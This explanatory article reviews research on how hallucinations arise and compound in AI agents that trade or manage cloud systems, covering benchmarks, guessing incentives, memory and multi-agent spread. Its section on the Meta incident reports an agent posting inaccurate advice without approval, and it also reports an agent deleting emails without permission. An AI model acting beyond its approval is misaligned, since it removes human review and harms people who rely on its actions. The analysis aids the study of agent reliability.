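# How hallucinations compound when AI agents trade securities and run cloud systems

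## What is an agent's decision loop, and what counts as a hallucination inside it?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. A trading agent uses tools that fetch prices and place orders. A cloud operations agent keeps rented servers and the services on them running, using tools that read error messages and change settings. An agent works in a decision loop, in which it repeatedly observes, reasons, acts and records the result.

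A hallucination, in the everyday sense, is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. In *Agentic AI in the Wild*, the outline of a 2026 research workshop, Chrysos, Li and colleagues argue that the problem grows when models make sequences of decisions without continuous human oversight. How large the problem is depends partly on the definition of hallucination, which varies among researchers.

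### The parts of an agent

The language model chooses what the agent does next. A conventional trading program follows prewritten rules, such as selling a share when it drops below $90. A language model can read a news story, a table of prices and a list of holdings, in whatever form they arrive, and write out the next step. It can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which is the text the surrounding software supplies, including the instructions, earlier steps and latest results.

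Nothing carries over from one call of the model to the next unless the software supplies it again. The software can keep the whole transcript in the context, or it can use stored memory, which is a file or database that the agent writes to and reads back later. Tools are ordinary programs that the model uses by writing a request. The request names a tool and gives its arguments, such as which share to trade and how many. The software then runs the request and adds the result to the context.

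Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the field, write the loop down formally. The environment has a true state *s*, which the agent cannot see in full, so the agent keeps a belief state *b*, its working picture of that environment. From *b* and the goal it makes a plan, turns the plan into an action *a*, receives some feedback *r* and a new observation *o*, and updates its memory *m*. Then it forms its next belief:

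bₜ₊₁ = L(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

An agent believes something only in the sense that *b* contains it. It forms each new belief partly from the old one, so a mistake can persist.

### One turn of the loop

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated accounts at live market prices for 50 trading days. In each turn, the agent receives its holding in each security (its position), current prices and recent news. (An account can also have a short position, which means it owes shares because it sold ones it did not own, but the stock accounts in LiveTradeBench do not allow this.) Tools filter the news and calculate price changes, and memory supplies the last few observations. The model writes out its reasoning before choosing a target allocation, which is a percentage for each security and for cash, adding up to 100.

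Suppose an account holds 40 shares of company A at $100, 20 shares of company B at $200 and $2,000 in cash, for a total of $10,000. The model's target is 30% in A, 50% in B and 20% in cash. Ordinary software calculates that $3,000 buys 30 shares of A and $5,000 buys 25 shares of B, so it sells ten shares of A and buys five of B. Traders call this rebalancing. On a real exchange, an order is "filled" only when somebody takes the other side of the trade, which can happen late, in part or not at all. LiveTradeBench leaves out this stage. Yu and colleagues score the result on several measures, including drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its highest point to a later low. An account that climbs to $12,000 and then drops to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%.

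In an invented cloud example, customers of an online shop suddenly cannot pay, and monitoring software raises an alert. The payment service is a production system, meaning a live system that real users depend on. The agent's context now holds the alert, the operator's instructions ("restore payments, do not touch the database") and perhaps a stored note on the last similar failure. The agent uses one tool to fetch the logs, the time-stamped messages that programs write as they run, and another to list recent software releases. A new version went live nine minutes before the errors began. The model infers that the release caused the failure, and the agent runs a rollback, a command that restores the previous version. It reads the output, checks the error rate again, and either closes the alert or goes through the loop again. Engineers call the search for the original fault root cause analysis.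 Here the timing points to the release, but the errors may have another cause.

A trading or cloud agent sees the state of its account or servers only through what its tools return. Designs differ in how much they rely on the agent's own records. LiveTradeBench gives the agent its true holdings at every step, whereas the trading agents tested in *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) read theirs from a stored file between sessions. A careful operator would compare that file with the broker's record before letting the agent act, a check known as reconciliation.

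### Three kinds of unfaithful action

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that suits this loop well. Under it, an agent hallucinates when its action is unfaithful to something in its context: the task instructions, the history of its own steps, or its current observations of the environment. The examples in the table are invented.

| Unfaithful to | Portfolio agent | Server agent |
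|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Puts 25% of the account in one share, citing a client's wish for "more growth" that appears nowhere in its instructions | Deletes old backups to save money, though the task was to find a fault |
| Execution history | Repeats a purchase that its own log shows it made an hour ago | Proceeds on the basis that it has saved a copy of the settings, though no such step appears in its log |
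| Environment | Trades on a made-up price after the price tool returns an error | Carries on as if a rollback had worked, though the output reports a failure |

TradeTrap records a case in which an agent hallucinated about its own history. The agent bought nine Apple shares on 22 October, sold everything on the 23rd, and on the 24th reasoned as though it still held the nine shares and did nothing. Because Yan and colleagues had been feeding the agent false prices and this is a single episode, it shows that the error can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

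MIRAGE-Bench includes a clear example of a hallucination about the environment, set in a simulated company. The agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its click to open the second conversation failed, and the screen still showed the chat with the first colleague, Mike Chen. The agent assumed that it had switched chats, and sent Mike the second colleague's password.

To collect such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran agents on existing tests, froze the context just before a likely mistake, and asked about twelve models for the next action. Another model judged the answers. Among models with complete results, 29% to 44% of the actions were hallucinations. The researchers chose moments that tend to cause mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary work. The judging model also agreed with human graders only about three-quarters of the time.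 The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their scores have become outdated faster than the paper's categories of hallucination.

The definition also distinguishes hallucination from ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. An agent that reads a company's accounts correctly, buys the shares and loses money has made a bad bet, but it has not hallucinated. The same is true if the agent in the payment example reads every log correctly and still blames the wrong release. An agent can also overstep its instructions without believing anything false. Such disobedience matters here only when it rests on an instruction or permission that the model made up.

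### Where in the loop hallucinations arise

Lin and colleagues instead classify hallucinations by where they occur in the agent's loop. Their five types are hallucinations of reasoning (a plausible plan that is logically flawed or unsupported), execution (a tool that does not exist or does not fit, or invented arguments), perception (an observation that departs from the real environment), memory, and communication (one agent passing inaccurate or fabricated information to another). The scheme helps developers decide where to put a check, but it is less consistent as a definition. Lin and colleagues say hallucination arises within the agent's own processes, yet they also include outdated memories and faulty sensors. A distorted camera lens, for example, is a hardware fault that can mislead a model even when the model itself is working correctly.

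*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination even more broadly. One of its five categories is incorrect messages from the user. It also labels a run as hallucinated whenever the run ends in a coherent answer that differs from the correct one, so the label does not distinguish hallucination from ordinary error. Before discussing disagreements, the human annotators agreed on a hallucination's category about 82% of the time. Hallucination percentages from different studies therefore cannot be compared without checking what each study counted.

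Hallucinations are least disputable in tool use, because software can compare each request with the list of tools that exist. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) did this for ten models and counted 322 hallucinations, in which a model called a nonexistent tool or passed an argument that no tool declares. The invented tools clustered where models wrote their requests as free text with no required format. Iyer also notes that this check cannot catch borrowed arguments that look exactly like those in a valid call. An everyday example would be a restart command that names an existing server other than the intended one.

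### Four sources of a false premise

A false premise is anything untrue that an agent treats as fact, whoever is to blame for it. Suppose an agent believes that an account holds 100 Apple shares when it holds none. It could have come to this in four ways:

- **Invention.** The agent never looked up the holdings, and the model wrote down a number.
- **Misreading.** A tool returned 100 shares of Amazon and none of Apple, and the model took the figure from the wrong row.
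- **An outdated record.** The stored file lists 100 shares, which was true on Monday. The account sold them on Tuesday and the file never caught up.
- **False data from others.** A faulty or hostile data service reports 100 shares.

Invention, misreading, an outdated record and false data can each produce the same order to sell 100 shares, and if the broker permits short sales, the account ends up owing 100 shares. Only invention and misreading are hallucinations in the strict sense. When the record is outdated or the data is false, the model has used its input faithfully, and a better model might do no better with the same input.

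Relying on the outdated record does count as a hallucination if the context also holds a newer entry showing Tuesday's sale, because the error is then unfaithful to the history. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) test for this under the name "stale memory", meaning reliance on an old value when more recent output is in view. They argue that misreading a fact, misremembering a decision and trusting misinformation are different failures with different remedies. These categories can blur in practice, because models in their simulated grid worlds tended to trust written notices over what they could observe directly. False data from others can therefore lead a model to misread true data.

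Experiments on trading agents mostly use false data as a stand-in for hallucination, by planting fake news or altering the holdings that an agent reads. Hallucinations are unpredictable and vary from run to run, whereas an experimenter can plant a falsehood at a chosen moment and compare the result with a clean run. These tests can show what an agent does with a false premise, but not how often it would have produced one unaided. Planted data may also mislead an agent more easily than a real hallucination would. For example, TradeTrap's hijacked tools returned false prices together with matching false posts from social media. A number that a model has made up usually has no such support, and checking the broker's record again would expose it.

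### Why models guess

An agent that lacks information could look again, ask a person or stop, but models often guess instead. In one MIRAGE-Bench case, a colleague asked the agent which department had organised a meeting, and the context didn't contain the answer. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, and GPT-4o also supplied an answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for open-ended conversation encourages this kind of guessing.

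The best-developed explanation of why models hallucinate comes from a team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that both training and testing reward guessing, and *Nature* published the fuller version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. It can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model that has seen it once or never can only produce a plausible date. In the team's simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

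A model cannot have learned facts of this kind in training, such as an account's holdings this morning or the name of a server created yesterday. An agent can look them up, so the pressure to invent them should matter most when the lookup fails or the model skips it.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests work against it because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L if it answers and zero if it abstains, so it should answer only when p is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 75% when the penalty is 3 points and zero when there is no penalty, in which case any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point to a test of factual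 questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy but got over three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth. The second is that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The two claims may be compatible despite appearing to contradict each other, since Xu's definition seems to count "I don't know" as a mismatch too. When an agent manages money or servers, abstaining is clearly better than giving a false answer.

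Recent models also still have trouble abstaining. HalluWorld, by Liu and colleagues, put 529 deliberately difficult questions to models about long transcripts of software work in a Linux terminal, which are close to what a server agent reads. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, was wrong on 0.9% of questions about a value shown in the transcript, but on 23.1% of questions where the right answer was "cannot determine". For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 9.5% and 39.4%. These are not failure rates for working agents, because the models only answered questions about another agent's transcript. More reasoning time did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 abstained correctly most often at its high reasoning setting, but at low, medium and extra-high it did worse than with no reasoning.

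## Why does a false answer in chat usually do less damage than one an agent acts on?

A model that guesses when it should abstain can write the same false sentence in a chat or in an agent's decision loop, and the damage depends on what happens next. Suppose a company set up a database called orders-test-2 for a trial and later began keeping customers' refund requests in it. A model that has seen only the name writes, "This database is an unused test copy." The name makes that plausible, but the model hasn't checked whether anyone uses the database.

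### The same sentence in a chat and in an agent

An engineer pastes her company's monthly cloud bill into the chat and asks which items it could do without. The model replies that orders-test-2 is an unused test copy and is safe to delete. The answer is false, but the database is untouched. To act on the answer, she must log in to the cloud provider's website, find the database and delete it herself. The website shows that programs connected to the database 300 times in the past hour, and it requires her to type the database's name before deleting it.

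The agent gets a broader request, to cut the bill by removing whatever the company doesn't use, and the engineer gives it permission to delete. It fetches the list of databases. The model then writes the same false sentence as a step in its reasoning and calls the deletion tool. The software runs the request and reports success. Customers can no longer get refunds, but the agent's context shows only that the deletion succeeded, so it moves on to the next item on the bill.

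A person could have stopped the error at these points:

| Stage | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model writes anything | The engineer can supply the facts that the bill leaves out | She can also withhold permission to delete |
| Between the false sentence and the deletion | She can doubt the answer, ask a colleague or notice the 300 connections | She can refuse the request, but only if the software pauses to ask her |
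| After the deletion | She can restore a backup, and knows which command caused the trouble | She can restore a backup, once she has found out what the agent did |

### Five differences between the two

The most obvious difference is that in chat, a person decides whether to act on the model's answer. Before she deletes anything, she may have information that the model lacks, such as the fact that the refunds team moved its records in June. This protects the company only if she thinks about the answer. An engineer who pastes the model's commands into her terminal without reading them provides almost no protection.

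The agent also acts sooner. It can send its request within seconds of generating the false sentence, whereas the engineer in the chat might not carry out the deletion until later that day. That delay gives her and her colleagues time to notice the mistake.

Permissions limit what a chat model or an agent can do. A model in a plain chat window can only produce text, and the engineer acts with her own access rights. An agent acts with whatever rights its operator has granted, which may be wider than the task needs. If this agent could only read the list of databases, it would report its false claim to the engineer, and she would be in the same position as in the chat.

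A false answer on a screen does no damage if the reader ignores it, but an agent's mistake has to be undone. How much can be undone depends on the system. With a backup from last night, the company loses only the morning's refund requests instead of all of them. Trades are harder to undo, because an account can't take back a filled order and can only trade again at the new price. An agent that wrongly sells 100 shares at $50 and buys them back at $52 has lost $200 plus fees.

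Finally, an agent may save the error. A false sentence in a chat often stays in that conversation, although some chat products also keep memories. If an agent wrongly writes "orders-test databases are unused" to its memory, it could treat that note as fact on its next run and delete orders-test-3.

### When a chatbot's answer cost money

Chat errors can still do harm. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver at the airline's reduced fare for bereaved relatives. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that the website's chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". In fact, the airline did not accept applications after travel, as a page linked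 in the chatbot's answer explained.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for a total of more than 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction well within 90 days. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. It argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024, it ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

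The chatbot could not sell a ticket or grant a refund, so only Moffatt could act on its answer. Moffatt booked the first flight the same day, without a delay that might have helped, and had good reason to trust the answer because it came from the company that set the policy. The tribunal could order money back 15 months later, but it could not undo the trip, and it accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

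*New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that presents a framework for studying AI hallucinations, lists the Air Canada case among the consequences of hallucination. The ruling does not establish what caused the error, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or an employee may have written it into a scripted reply.

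### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide many more examples, usually with a clearer cause. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the false cases instead of correcting the record.

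Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, listed 1,455 cases worldwide by 17 May 2026. His total was 2,334 in late November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an *ABA Journal* interview with him. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits false citations that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

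The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when the interview appeared on 23 November. The latest figures may rise, because he adds cases as they come to light. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the problem as accelerating, because American courts produced 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Both can be right, since 2026 has been much worse than 2025 but has improved during the year. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Nobody can calculate an error rate from his count without knowing how many filings drew on a chatbot.

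The most common penalty is a warning, which was the result in 21 of 50 rulings that Charlotin lists for two weeks of January 2026. Some penalties were much harsher. A court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim, and a federal court in Washington State struck a litigant's filings from the record. Legal Reader reports that fines and other monetary sanctions have passed $1.15 million in total, according to LawDistrict's analysis of the American cases.

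A court filing has several of the protections that the engineer had in the chat. Days or weeks usually pass before a judge rules on it, so the opposing lawyer and the court have time to look up every citation, and the litigant can often correct or withdraw the filing. These checks catch many invented cases before they affect a judgment, though they take up everyone's time.

Chat errors can also compound when a person keeps taking them back to the model. The lawyers in *Mata* did this when they used ChatGPT to produce the missing decisions. Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group had made a similar mistake. After the court caught them citing fake cases, they filed a corrected brief that cited more.

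### The Meta incident

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a serious security incident by writing a forum post. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the incident after seeing internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The tool resembled OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. Meta's agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

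The advice was inaccurate, and an employee followed it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies the employee as the person who had asked the question. For almost two hours, employees could access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and that the agent should have shown its reply only to the engineer who requested it.

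Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". A disclaimer in the footer identified the reply as coming from a bot, and the employee's own message in the thread showed that the employee knew this. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

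Meta's defence is correct about the final step. A person changed the settings, just as a person bought the tickets in the Air Canada case, and a wrong answer from a human colleague could have had the same result. But the agent also acted when it posted on the forum without approval, which meant the engineer could not read the advice before others were able to follow it. That review might not have helped. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer anyway, though it also suggests that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. The disclaimer stated where the advice came from, which gave readers a reason to check it but did not show them what was wrong.

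It is also unclear whether the agent hallucinated. Futurism describes the episode as partly "AI hallucination", but The Verge reports only that the information was inaccurate, which could also describe an ordinary error. In a more direct case the month before, according to The Verge, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without permission.

We can't tell from these cases whether chat or agents do more damage overall, because their errors become public in different ways. Courts publish their rulings, so a researcher can count invented citations, but the public learned of Meta's incident because somebody showed internal documents to a journalist.

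### What sets the stakes

A simple formula separates the things that matter. For a single claim, the expected loss is

L = p × (1 − c) × (1 − u) × D

Here p is the chance that the claim is false, and c is the chance that a person or an automatic check stops a false claim before anyone acts on it. D is the damage if someone does act on it, and u is the share of that damage the company can undo. Suppose one claim in 100 is false, a careful engineer stops nine false claims out of ten, and deleting the wrong database does $100,000 of damage, of which a backup would recover 80%.

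| Arrangement | c | u | Expected loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, careful engineer, backup | 90% | 80% | $20 |
| Agent that waits for the same engineer's approval, backup | 90% | 80% | $20 |
| Agent that deletes at once, backup | 0% | 80% | $200 |
| Agent that deletes at once, no backup | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |
| Chat, engineer who never checks, no backup | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the damage depends more on what someone does with an answer and how easily they can undo it than on whether the answer came from a chatbot or an agent. Chat errors usually do less damage because a person normally has to act on them, which raises c. An agent that waits for approval can be just as safe, as long as the person approving its requests keeps reading them.

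An agent's tools can also help by lowering p. Before deleting orders-test-2, the agent could have asked the cloud provider how many programs had connected to it that day. The query changes nothing, and its result would have contradicted the claim that orders-test-2 was unused. A chat model with no tools could only have suggested that the engineer check.

In legal research, for example, the Free Law Project, a non-profit that Hicks writes for, lets AI assistants search its CourtListener database so they can look up real cases instead of guessing. The lookup shows whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. Occasionally the reference source is wrong too. In *Gharavi v. Google*, one of the January rulings in Charlotin's list, a lawyer had taken a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, and the court declined to impose sanctions.

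A test helps only if the agent runs it at the right time and reads the result correctly. The agent in MIRAGE-Bench that sent a password to the wrong colleague did so with that colleague's name on its screen. Timing matters most when an action is hard to reverse. Agents can often use feedback to recover from a mistake, but if that feedback is a series of failed refunds, it arrives after the database is already gone.

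## How does one false statement spread through an agent's later steps?

A false statement about a database can do all its damage through one deletion, or gradually by influencing what an agent does over many later steps.

Suppose Company A repeats its old profit forecast, but a trading agent misreads the announcement and writes, "Company A raised its profit forecast this morning." The model may then produce more text that agrees with this sentence, such as an explanation of why profits are growing. The agent may search for news about the raised forecast and pick out articles that seem to fit. It may save "A: forecast raised" to its memory. It may buy 200 shares, so that tomorrow's account contains a large position in A. It may also pass the claim to another agent that sets risk limits, which may accept it as true.

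Researchers have run controlled experiments on how a model's earlier text and actions affect its later steps. The evidence on searching and memory is mostly descriptive.

### The model builds on its own text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its context. Because the model is trained to predict what comes next, it can be more likely to write a sentence that supports an earlier false claim than one that withdraws it.

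Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified the answer afterwards. In one case GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is actually 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it was not.

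In what Zhang and colleagues call hallucination snowballing, a model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to support it, including claims it can recognise as false in other contexts. When tested on this recognition, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the earlier context, because the question in the new session was also narrower and easier than the original. Only false claims reached this stage, so a model inclined to say "no" would also have scored well.

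The models did much better when told to think step by step before answering. Their error rate fell to zero on the senators, to 10% or less on the primes and to 30% or less on the flights. This suggests that answering too early caused many of the original mistakes. Snowballing still occurred, though, because one false step in the reasoning could lead to another. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

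Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of past errors more directly. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

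An error can affect an agent's later steps in two ways. If an agent records $5,000 in cash when the account has $2,000, every later balance will be $3,000 too high, even if the agent never makes another mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that past errors also made new errors more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. To keep inherited errors out of their measure, they counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the previous total was wrong.

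A long history can reduce accuracy even if it contains no mistakes, so the researchers also measured accuracy with an error-free history of the same length. The largest models they tested, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were almost perfect with the error-free history. Greater size had largely solved the problem of length, but these models still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

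Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards them for completing the task instead of continuing the text. Another is that they reasoned through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. An agent that manages servers can't fully work this way, because it needs its history to know which commands it has already run.

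*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked long factual answers from small open models claim by claim. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters made an unsupported claim 29% of the time right after a supported one, and about 50% of the time right after an unsupported one, which is 1.71 times as often. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a previous error multiplied the risk by only 1.08.

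Larger models made fewer errors overall. On one test, 37% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were supported, compared with 75% of the largest model's. But each error a larger model made was a stronger sign that another would follow.

False claims can also cluster because part of an answer covers a difficult subject. To test whether one false claim causes the next, Chakrabarti intervened right after a false claim, making the model less likely to choose words where its probabilities differed unusually from a stronger model's. This prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have come next. The result supports a causal link within a piece of writing, but the models were not using tools, which may let an agent notice the first error.

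### The agent looks for evidence that fits

A tool helps only if the agent asks it the right question. An agent that searches for "why company A raised its forecast" has already assumed that the company raised it, which is what the agent should be checking. It may then mistake an article about last year's growth for an explanation.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for such chains in deep research agents, which search the web over many rounds and write a report. They selected 100 tasks likely to produce hallucinations, including 25 questions they had altered to have no correct answer. They split the runs of six systems into individual claims and actions, and checked these using software and language models.

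For three of the systems, made by Google (Gemini), OpenAI and Salesforce, enough of the intermediate work was visible to draw a graph of how errors might depend on one another. Each point in the graph is an error, and an arrow from error A to error B means that B may rest on A. The researchers drew an arrow in two situations:

- **Between two similar errors.** A model trained to compare sentences judged that one false claim followed logically from another.
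- **From a claim to an action.** A language model judged that a planned action was reasonable in itself but relied on an earlier hallucinated claim.

Zhan and colleagues then traced the arrows back to the source errors and divided each run into three equal parts. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of source errors came in the first third. Salesforce's open-source system had fewer early source errors, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it had trouble staying coherent as its context grew. When they replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 tasks, the share of errors in the last third hardly changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. The pattern may therefore depend more on how the system organises its work than on the model it uses.

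These graphs show the order of the errors and plausible connections between them, but not that one error caused another. Two connected errors may be the same false claim stated twice, or both may come from one misleading web page. Source errors will also tend to come early in any such graph, since an error near the end of a run has little time to cause others. A stronger test would correct the early claim, run the agent again from that point and see whether the later errors disappear.

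*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of experiments on long tasks, makes a similar distinction. It accepts causal claims from studies that inject errors into a model's history and from a natural experiment that compared runs of the same model on the same task. It treats most other evidence as observational, because a hard task can cause both an early error and a later failure.

Hallucinations also rarely spread into actions in the study of research agents. The six systems fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims, but in the five that showed their plans, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination. A few such actions could still do serious harm, because one misguided search can redirect the rest of a run, but the low rates don't fit well with the study's description of a strong "domino effect".

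The study found better evidence that agents give too much weight to what they read first. The systems made much less use of material they retrieved late in a run, even when it tended to be more relevant. They also favoured repeated information. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. An agent that behaves this way could easily miss a single late correction, such as the company's own statement that its forecast had not changed. The study did not test whether agents prefer evidence that supports their own false claims, so that part of the mechanism remains plausible but unmeasured.

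### The agent saves the error

A saved error is harder to catch in a later session because the original evidence may be gone. The trading agent's first context held both the company's announcement and the agent's misreading of it. The next day, its context may contain only the note "A: forecast raised", with no source and no warning that the claim is unchecked.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same problem with other things that agents save, including tables, plans, half-finished code and guesses about the cause of a fault. Agents reuse this material in later steps as if it were correct. The final result can match the saved material and still be wrong, for example because an early step left out a filter and some items were counted twice. As the work grows, agents tend to patch individual parts instead of rechecking their assumptions.

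Memory can also affect which action an agent chooses. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how AI systems learn during use, describes an agent that retrieves the wrong memory at one step and therefore picks the wrong skill at the next. For example, an agent that manages servers might retrieve its note on last month's full disk, start a clean-up and delete the logs it needed to diagnose today's fault. These accounts explain how saved errors spread, but they do not measure how often they do.

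### The agent acts, and the world changes

Once the agent has bought 200 shares of company A because of its false claim, the broker's record correctly shows the shares. They would remain in the account even if the claim were deleted from the agent's history. If the agent reads the broker's record the next day, it may treat the large position as a sign that somebody had a good reason to buy.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated an agent's history from the condition of the system it was working on. One experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with a shared database. They let an agent work until it first changed the data, then froze the run. They either left the change in the database or undid it, and separately showed the agent a message that the change had succeeded or failed. GPT-5.5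 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each combination, in 1,040 runs across 65 tasks. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

| | The agent reads that the change succeeded | The agent reads that the change failed |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

False messages lowered the success rate in both situations, by 17 percentage points when they reported success and by 10 points when they reported failure, compared with true messages. False reports of success did more harm, probably because the agent had less reason to repeat the missing step. False reports of failure could lead the agent to repeat a change it had already made, which for the trading agent would mean buying its 200 shares twice. In the 40 tasks where the change added a new row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again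 in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

Because the researchers set both the message and the database themselves, they could measure cause and effect. However, the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned, and this difference in wording may explain part of the effect. The researchers repeated the test on six other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. In six of the eight models tested in total, the benefit of a success message clearly depended on whether the change was actually in the database, by the researchers' stricter statistical standard. GPT-4o mini was the least affected, partly because it repeated the step in more than half of its runs regardless of the message.

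An agent can also end up in this position without receiving a false message. Pakhomov and colleagues also used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right entry for each square. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 runs. In 393 of those (37%), the grid held a wrong entry that a tool had confirmed as saved. The agent could tell from the confirmation that the entry had been stored, but not whether it was correct. Similarly, a broker's confirmation that an order has gone through does not show whether buying the shares was a good idea.

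### The agent passes the claim to another agent

Some systems divide a job among several agents. One may read the news, another choose the trades and a third check the risk. If the first agent passes on "forecast raised" without the announcement itself, the others can't easily check that conclusion.

A second agent may also correct the first. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied both outcomes with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The models wrote about ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a question, and each later model received the question and all previous answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers ran 250 chains of two models and 250 of three. They scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a language model's judgment.

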